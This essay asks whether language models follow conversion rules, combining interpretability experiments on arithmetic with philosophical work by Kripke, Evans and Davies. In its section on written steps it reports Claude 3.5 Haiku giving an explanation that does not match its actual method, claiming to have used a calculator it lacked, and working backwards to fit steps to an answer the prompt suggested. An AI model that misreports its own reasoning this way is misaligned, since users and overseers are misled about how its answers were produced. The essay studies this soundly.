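The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the states at "B = 5" and hardly at all on those at the earlier "B = 2 + 3". The model therefore seems to copy the written result instead of calculating it again. If it converts temperatures in the same way, it adds 32 to the 78.66 it has already written. In models outside the Qwen family, the question had a weak effect of its own on the value written for B.

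In an experiment in the 2024 version, the question influenced Qwen2.5-7B's final answer only through the chain the model wrote. The researchers patched the states in the question that their probe could read B from. When the model could write a new chain, its final answer changed to the patched value every time. When they made it keep the original chain, the answer never changed.

### Steps that stay unwritten

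Kudo and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B examples with shorter answers. The table shows how often (in percent) the model solved the puzzle in each format, and how often probes could read the two values before it began to write.

| What the model writes | Puzzles solved | B readable beforehand | A readable beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 100 | 50.5 | 17.9 |
| Results only (B = 5, A = 6) | 99.5 | 69.7 | 34.8 |
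| Answer only (A = 6) | 77.8 | 69.1 | 40.8 |

Writing just the intermediate result was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. When the examples had shorter answers, both values were also easier to read from the hidden states before the model started writing. Apparently the model does more of the calculation beforehand when it has less room to do it in writing. A test of internal conversion should therefore ask for an immediate answer, because the hidden states before a written chain may understate how much the model can calculate internally.

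When the model wrote only the answer, probes could read B at some point in its output 79% of the time, although B never appeared in the text. This doesn't establish that the model computed B as an intermediate step, because a probe could get B, which is 5, by subtracting the 1 in the question from the answer, 6. Probes could also read B 69% of the time before the model wrote anything. Subtraction is a less likely explanation for that result, because A was readable much less often at that point. However, Kudo and colleagues used only probes for this format, so we can't tell whether the model used B to get its answer.

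In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a clearer example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLPs built from "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features influenced one another. To check a trace, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and observed the effect on its output.

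In one example, the model correctly completed the prompt "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The features for adding 4 and 5 promoted 9 as an answer. Other features, which respond to the form of the expression, indicated that a multiplication remained, and later features used the 9 to get 27. Converting 30 °C to Fahrenheit in one pass would similarly require the model to compute 54 (30 × 9/5) and then add 32 to it. The researchers call this trace "suggestive" of a general strategy, but the numbers are so small that the model could have memorised every step.

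Another approach is to train a second model to describe a hidden state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from that description. As of 2026, the openly available versions are unreliable at revealing unwritten calculations. When the original model solves a competition maths problem without writing any steps, the description often mentions the correct answer and sometimes a plausible method, but rarely a coherent series of steps. When it does include coherent steps, the describing model may have made them up to connect a question and answer it recovered from the hidden state. The reconstructions are also too imprecise to distinguish versions of a problem that differ in one number. A description that mentions multiplying by 1.8 would therefore be weak evidence that the original model had done so, and one that mentions 78.66 would need checking by intervention.

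### The method that a model describes

Researchers can also ask the model how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the sum 36 + 59 and compared the model's explanation with the calculation they had traced.

Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the total, using features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Like an entry in a memorised addition table, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

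When the researchers asked the model in a conversation for 36 + 59, it answered 95, and the trace showed the same features. Asked how it got that answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. That explanation doesn't match the trace. The model did combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, but it got the tens from the estimate, so it didn't need to carry anything.

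Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the method taught in school. It learns to add as training adjusts its parameters, and those adjustments need not produce the method the text describes.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside explicit sums. It helps the model predict the year of a journal citation from the volume number, such as 1995 for volume 36 of *Polymer*. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. A model could reuse such features when it adds 32 to a temperature, without any mechanism specific to conversion.

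The two paths would need far more precision to convert 43.7 °C to 110.66 °F. Even with the last digit known, the possible answers are only 0.1 apart, so the estimate would have to be within 0.05 degrees, while for 36 + 59 an estimate within 5 is enough. Relative to the size of the answer, that is more than a hundred times as precise. A model that gets such conversions right in a direct answer must therefore have other cues for the middle digits or use a different method.

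If a model answers "110.66" and then explains that it multiplied 43.7 by 1.8 and added 32, the explanation is not evidence that it used the formula, because it could give the same explanation after a lookup. Liu and colleagues' experiments with linear functions suggested the same thing.

The trace has limits. The researchers say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes. The stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, and all the evidence comes from one model. But a single clear mismatch is enough to show that a model can give a correct explanation while using a different method.

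### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model can use steps written before its answer to reach that answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. However, the steps may not reflect how it gets its numbers. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 as part of a longer problem. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation.

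In one problem, the model had to calculate a cosine and then multiply it by 5. When the prompt suggested a final answer of 4, the model worked backwards and gave the cosine as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the written steps to match. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root correctly whatever the prompt suggested. A familiar conversion is probably more like the square root. If a user mentions an expected result for a conversion from an obscure unit, and the model can't recall the conversion factor, it might write steps that fit that result.

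Putting a mistake in a chain is another way to test whether the chain matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and let them finish it. In one version they introduced an arithmetic error, and in another they restated an intermediate result in a different unit, such as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Each condition had 100 problems. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the models with the original and altered beginnings.

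| Model | Wrong sum: original → altered | Changed unit: original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 → 39 | 85 → 74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| Average of all 13 | 96 → 78 | 95 → 86 |

In one problem, the altered solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini carried it forward, halving 54 to get 27 instead of 28. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash identified a similar mistake, recalculated the value and got the right answer. Mistral Large redid the steps of that second problem correctly without identifying the mistake.

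Those corrections don't show that the models could reach the answer without written steps, because both wrote out the calculation again. They replaced the faulty steps with correct ones and could then have relied on the new steps, just as GPT-4o mini relied on the old ones.

The results for changed units are harder to interpret because the altered values were correct, and many questions asked how long something takes without naming a unit. A model could answer correctly in seconds and still be marked wrong. But GPT-4o mini also answered 9,600 seconds to a question that asked for minutes. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected the solution's switch from minutes to seconds.

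These experiments support the view that a model can carry out a conversion procedure by writing out the steps. If changing a written step changes the answer as the rule requires, the model is carrying out a procedure over many forward passes, using the text as memory. Kudo and colleagues' fixed chains come close to meeting this condition for one-digit sums. The model may still use lookup or heuristics within a step, much as a person multiplying on paper relies on memorised times tables.

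No one in these studies edited the steps of a temperature conversion, but the test would be simple. A researcher could change 78.66 to 88.66 in a written conversion of 43.7 °C to Fahrenheit, then make the model answer immediately so that it can't write a correction. An answer of 120.66 would mean the model used the written product.

The test should also include 37 °C, because its conversion may be determined before the model writes anything. Kudo and colleagues cite Cox (2025), who found that on some tasks that need only factual knowledge, a model's final answer could be predicted from its hidden state before it wrote any steps. If the researcher changed the written product from 66.6 to 76.6 and the model still answered 98.6, the written steps would not have determined the answer, even if every original step was correct.

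## When is it correct to say that a model follows a conversion rule?

The claim that a model follows the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit can mean that its answers agree with 1.8c + 32, that it can state that formula, or that the process producing its answers has the formula's structure. In the third case, one part of the network supplies 1.8, another supplies 32, and the product 1.8c goes into the addition. Each of these three claims can be true when the other two are false.

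| Example | Answers agree | Can state the rule | Structure in the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A printed table of whole degrees from 0 to 100 °C | Yes, within its range | No | No |
| A student who recites the formula but guesses the temperatures | No | Yes | No |
| A chip that multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, wired to a broken display | No | No | Yes |

Language models provide less extreme cases. How well GPT-3.5-turbo predicted a linear function's output was almost unrelated to whether it could state the function. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a sum included carrying a 1, but carrying played no part in how it computed the answer. When Llama 3.1 8B named the wrong month, it had usually added correctly and only made a mistake when converting the total back into a month.

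### A rule that changes at 10,000 degrees

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that no finite list of answers can pick out a single rule. His argument applies even to agreement, which seems the easiest of the three to establish because it takes only a list of temperatures and a calculator.

In Kripke's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) presents it, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions, but if she meant "quus", she should have answered 5. Kripke called the suggestion "absolutely wild". Because it is logically possible, some fact about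 her ought to refute it, but he argued that every candidate fact fails to do so.

A version for temperatures needs two functions:

F(c) = 1.8c + 32

G(c) = 1.8c + 32 below 10,000 °C, and 5 from 10,000 °C upwards

Suppose a model has never converted a temperature of 10,000 °C or more, in training or since, so all its correct answers fit both functions. If a researcher asks it to convert 20,000 °C, an answer of 36,032 °F rules out G. But that answer doesn't rule out a function that changes at 30,000 °C, and no finite number of questions can rule out every such function.

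Being able to state the formula doesn't show that a model follows it. Kripke considered the reply that a person has a general instruction in mind, and answered that the instruction needs interpreting too. For example, "multiply" might stand for an operation that stops matching ordinary multiplication at 10,000. Lewis Carroll made the related point that one can accept every statement of a rule without acting on it. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, an essay by a teacher of a philosophy course on AI, applies Carroll's point to language models.

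*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) uses Kripke's argument against the way language models learn, concluding that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what an expression means. But Kripke aimed the argument at people, who have also done only finitely many sums. His sceptic even grants them a perfect memory and full access to their own minds. If the argument shows that no language model follows the Celsius conversion rule, it seems to show that no person does either.

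### Does looking inside help?

Kripke also considered machines that embody addition, and thought that appealing to them does not answer the sceptic. But looking inside a network can rule out some functions that are consistent with its answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an experiment that illustrates this, although the paper uses it for another purpose.

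In that experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 at 113, as hours do on a clock. Like GPT-J in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the network learned to add numbers as angles. Two numbers below 57 add up to at most 112, so for all such pairs the network gives the same answers as ordinary addition, but for 68 + 57 it gives 12 instead of 125.

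A researcher who had tested only numbers below 57 couldn't tell from the answers which kind of addition the network performs. The internal waves would show which kind it is, because they all repeat every 113 steps. The researcher could use them to predict the answer 12 before asking the question.

The philosopher David Lewis's reply to Kripke suggests another way to use the internals. He wrote that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and that nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do something different. In a network, one could search for a component that detects temperatures above 10,000 °C and changes the calculation. But failing to find one would not be enough to show that the network follows the conversion rule. The modular network has no component that detects 113, yet its sums wrap around at 113 because the angles it uses repeat after a full turn.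 One also has to work out what the mechanism does with large numbers.

The sceptic can still appeal to temperatures with too many digits for the model to read at once. Discussing the same problem for people, Simon Blackburn replied that a glass on Earth is disposed to break even in places it could never reach, and that a person may likewise be disposed to give sums she could never work out. Paul Boghossian objected that the glass would be the same object in those places, whereas the person would need a vastly larger brain. A model that could convert those temperatures might likewise have to be a different model. But this matters little for explaining how an actual model converts, because the rival rules agree on every question the model can read.

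Errors raise a harder problem. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If a model did the same when adding 32, it would convert 38 °C to 90.4 °F instead of 100.4 °F. We could say that it follows the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit rule but fails to carry, or that it correctly follows a different rule that has no carrying. Even a complete description of the model's internal computation would be consistent with both interpretations.

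Jared Warren has proposed a way to tell whether someone is making mistakes with one rule or following a different one. Roughly, a person means addition if the share of her answers that differ from the sum shrinks towards zero as she does more sums with nothing interfering with her thinking. By an equivalent test, GPT-4 in 2023 didn't follow the Celsius rule when it answered directly, since it got only a third of the whole-number temperatures right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proposal assumes what it should explain. If a person meant some other function, she would be making a mistake whenever she gave the sum instead, and Warren's description of normal conditions doesn't rule that out.

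So we seem to need a standard from outside the mechanism to call 90.4 a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz report two proposals for where such a standard comes from in the case of concepts, and both would also apply here. The first is that other people's assessments are enough. Users certainly assess conversions, and the word "Fahrenheit" keeps its meaning whatever a model does with it. The second is that an internal state gets its function from the history that selected it. Training selects states that help predict text, so a state that supplies the 32 would have the function of supplying it even when it fails to. But training tests predictions on a finite amount of text, which brings back Kripke's problem. Users' assessments avoid that problem, but they only mark answers right or wrong. They don't show whether a wrong answer comes from a slip in the ordinary procedure or from a different procedure.

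### A list and a theory with the same answers

The philosophers Gareth Evans (1981) and Martin Davies (1987) asked what would make it true that a person uses one theory and not another when both predict exactly the same outputs. This problem is narrower and closer to what interpretability researchers study.

*Interpreting Images*, a book chapter about how people understand pictures, describes a language Evans imagined with 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates, such as "John is happy". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence, which takes 100 axioms. Another gives the meaning of each name and each predicate, which takes 20 axioms, and derives the meanings of the sentences from those. Speakers who know the first theory will understand all 100 sentences in the same way as speakers who know the second.

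Ten numbers and ten pairs of units also give 100 conversions. A model could store 100 answers, or it could store ten factors, represent the ten numbers, and multiply. Four of the conversions are enough to show the difference:

| Number | Miles to kilometres | Pounds to kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 41.8 | 11.8 |
| 40 | 64.4 | 18.1 |

Evans held that someone *tacitly* knows the shorter theory if a single state helps to cause all the judgments that depend on one axiom. A person may know the theory in this way without being able to put it into words. In the conversion example, a single state that holds 1.609 would have to help cause the answers for both 26 and 40 miles. A speaker who knows only the list has a separate state for each answer.

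Crispin Wright worried that this definition is circular, because it explains knowing a name partly in terms of knowing predicates, and the other way round. Davies avoided the problem by referring only to whole sentences. Applied to the table, his condition is that the states that explain 41.8 and 18.1 must also be enough to explain 64.4 and 11.8. The first two answers together use both numbers and both factors, so a model that multiplies needs nothing new for the other two, while a model that only has a list needs two more entries.

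The condition also explains how someone can understand a sentence on first hearing it. For conversions, it suggests an experiment in which researchers could invent two units and teach a model a few conversions for each, using different numbers. If the model learned a factor for each unit, it should be able to convert the numbers it saw with one unit when they appear with the other, without further training. Treutlein and colleagues trained models on pairs of x and f(x), and those models did something similar when they stated and inverted functions they had seen only through examples.

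Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that some architectural features of language models do satisfy Davies's conditions for it, including the requirement that answers with a common element have a common cause. The argument is about what such models can acquire, so experiments are still needed to determine whether a given model has a single state for the mile-to-kilometre factor.

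### Damage and revision

On Evans's account, if a model stores one factor for converting miles to kilometres, ablating it should spoil every such conversion at once. If the model stores a list of answers instead, ablation should remove them one at a time.

Davies's counterexample is an imagined person whose brain has 100 compartments, each holding the meaning of one sentence. By coincidence, the compartments form a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate, and nutrients reach them along the rows and columns. Blocking the nutrients to John's row would make the person lose the meaning of every sentence about John. The losses would match the structure of the 20-axiom theory even though the person has only a list of sentence meanings.

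A language model could easily resemble this person. It might have an attention head that copies the word "miles" to the end of the prompt, and it would need that head whether it was looking up an answer in a list or looking up a conversion factor. Removing the head would make all the mile conversions fail, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the head stored the factor 1.609.

The opposite mistake is possible too, since a backup copy of the factor could hide the effect of ablating one.

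Davies therefore added a second condition, that if someone changes her mind about one sentence, the same underlying state should change her judgments about the related sentences. *Interpreting Images* gives the example of chess diagrams. A reader who learns that she has mistaken the symbol for the king in one diagram will read all diagrams differently. In the brain with 100 compartments, correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged.

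The table applies both tests to miles. The revision makes 10 miles come out as 17 kilometres, which corresponds to a factor of 1.7.

| Intervention | Plain list | List with a shared supply | Stored factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage what one answer depends on | That answer fails | That answer fails | Other mile conversions fail too |
| Damage what all mile conversions share | Nothing to damage | All fail | All fail |
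| Revise 10 miles to 17 km | 26 miles stays at 41.8 km | 26 miles stays at 41.8 km | 26 miles becomes 44.2 km |

Damaging a component that all mile conversions share has the same effect whether the model stores a conversion factor or a list of answers that depend on that component. Damaging a single entry would expose the list, but researchers would have to find that entry first. They can distinguish the two by changing a stored value and checking whether the other answers change to match it. Activation patching is therefore better suited to the question than ablation, because it can replace a value instead of just removing it. Causal abstraction, the framework behind distributed alignment search, similarly requires that changing an internal value change the model's outputs as the proposed rule predicts.

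Researchers could also fine-tune a model on the single false statement that 10 miles is 17 kilometres. If the model then converted 26 miles to 44.2 kilometres, that would be good evidence that it multiplies by a factor. If it still answered 41.8, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that normally multiplies might store the new statement as an exception.

A model can pass Davies's test without believing the rule. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) discusses arguments that tacit knowledge of this kind cannot be a genuine belief or other attitude towards a statement. A model could therefore have the conversion factor in the sense the test requires and still fail to state it when asked, so the second and third meanings of "follows the rule" are distinct.

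### Is a bag of heuristics a rule?

The test also applies to theories other than the list and the textbook formula. Suppose a model converts temperatures with rough cues, such as one for Celsius values in the forties. Each cue contributes to many answers, so damaging a cue affects all the answers that depend on it. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar when they silenced heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B. On the Evans–Davies account, such a model may tacitly know a theory of temperature conversion made up of many rough generalisations. It wouldn't be following 1.8c + 32, even if it gave the right answer every time.

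Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for more research into the algorithms that language models use. They think researchers have concentrated on improving performance and on isolated mechanisms, and know too little about these algorithms. They adopt the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. For temperatures, the computational level is the task of turning 43.7 °C into 110.66 °F, the algorithmic level is the sequence of steps, and the implementation level is the network's neurons and attention heads. Multiplying by 1.8 gives the same result as doubling and then subtracting a tenth, so the two methods differ only at the algorithmic level and not at the computational level.

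One research programme starts with hypotheses about how a model might solve a task. Researchers choose a task with known solution methods, work out which basic operations each method needs, and look for those operations inside the model. They then use ablations and other interventions to test what each operation does.

Eberle and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that transform inputs into outputs. Both a bag of heuristics and a lookup table meet that definition. They also set a stricter requirement, that the basic operations be mostly general-purpose and that models be able to combine them in new ways. The addition module that Llama 3.1 8B uses for numbers, months and hours looks like such an operation, but a cue for Celsius temperatures in the forties does not.

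Beckmann and Queloz ask instead when a model *understands* something, and distinguish three tiers:

- Conceptual understanding means having one internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear. A feature for miles might respond to "mi", "miles" and the word in other languages.
- State-of-the-world understanding links features into facts, such as that a marathon is about 26 miles long.
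- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact circuit that produces them all.

Their main example of the third tier is the modular addition network. It first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new examples rose to nearly 100%. At various points in training, Nanda and colleagues removed the general circuit to see how well the network did from memory, then removed everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. The circuit formed gradually, and accuracy on new examples jumped only when the network lost its memorised answers. The jump happened only when training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

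General language models don't seem to discard their heuristics in this way. Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B relied on heuristics throughout the stages of training they examined. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, some principled and some shallow, with no central control. They cite research on logical arguments in which a circuit for valid inference worked correctly, but circuits that responded to the plausibility of the statements overrode it. The same could happen to a temperature-conversion circuit. If a model were told to convert 37 °C to Fahrenheit using an offset of 50 instead of 32, it might compute 116.6 and still answer 98.6.

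A method from Merullo and colleagues could help to distinguish recalled conversions from computed ones. They separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind mostly stopped models from reciting memorised text and answering questions from memory, but left logical reasoning largely intact. If the same removal disrupted the conversion of 37 °C but not of 43.7 °C, that would suggest that the model recalls the first answer and computes the second.

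Some critics see models' reliance on what they learned in training as a sign that the models lack real intelligence. Beckmann and Queloz cite Mitchell (2025), who describes models as combining heuristics; Chollet (2024), who refers to program templates; and Kambhampati (2025), who refers to procedural knowledge. Only Mitchell's description conflicts with the idea that models follow rules. A program template for 1.8c + 32 would be a rule in the model, even if the model lacked other abilities.

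In reply, Beckmann and Queloz distinguish *crystallised* understanding, which training has fixed, from *fluid* understanding, which lets a model work out a new principle while answering. GPT-4's partial success with the Celsius formula and its failure with (7/5)x + 31 loosely fit this distinction. But the prompt stated the second function, so the model only had to apply it, and fluid understanding requires more than that.

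### People take shortcuts too

If using a mixture of methods means that a model doesn't follow a conversion rule, the same may be true of people. A traveller might remember that 20 °C is 68 °F, estimate other temperatures by doubling and adding 30, and use the formula only when she needs an accurate oven setting. Most of us would still say she knows how to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

*Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* makes a similar point about the tests we set. In an experiment by Yuntian Deng, OpenAI's o1-mini multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly but got only 69.2% of products right when one number had six digits and the other eight. We wouldn't ask a nine-year-old to do such hard problems before agreeing that she can multiply. We check her written work and forgive a few slips if she uses the right method. According to the essay, a model's written steps probably can't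 serve as the same kind of evidence, because they are more output and may not show how the model reached its answer. The essay presents examining the network itself as more promising.

Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts and competing mental processes. (The work they cite concerns human thinking in general, not unit conversion.) But they argue that people can override a shortcut, and that people look for a few principles to explain many cases. The traveller's estimate for 37 °C is 104 °F. If she remembers that normal body temperature is 98.6 °F, she will correct her estimate and keep her formula, because she treats the formula as the standard that her other methods have to meet.

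This lets us test whether the method that fits the rule determines the model's answer when its methods disagree, which is more specific than asking whether the model uses heuristics at all. In written reasoning this sometimes happens, as when Gemini 3 Flash corrected an error that researchers had planted in its working. In a direct answer, the equivalent would be a circuit that computes 1.8c + 32 and suppresses any conflicting remembered or estimated value.
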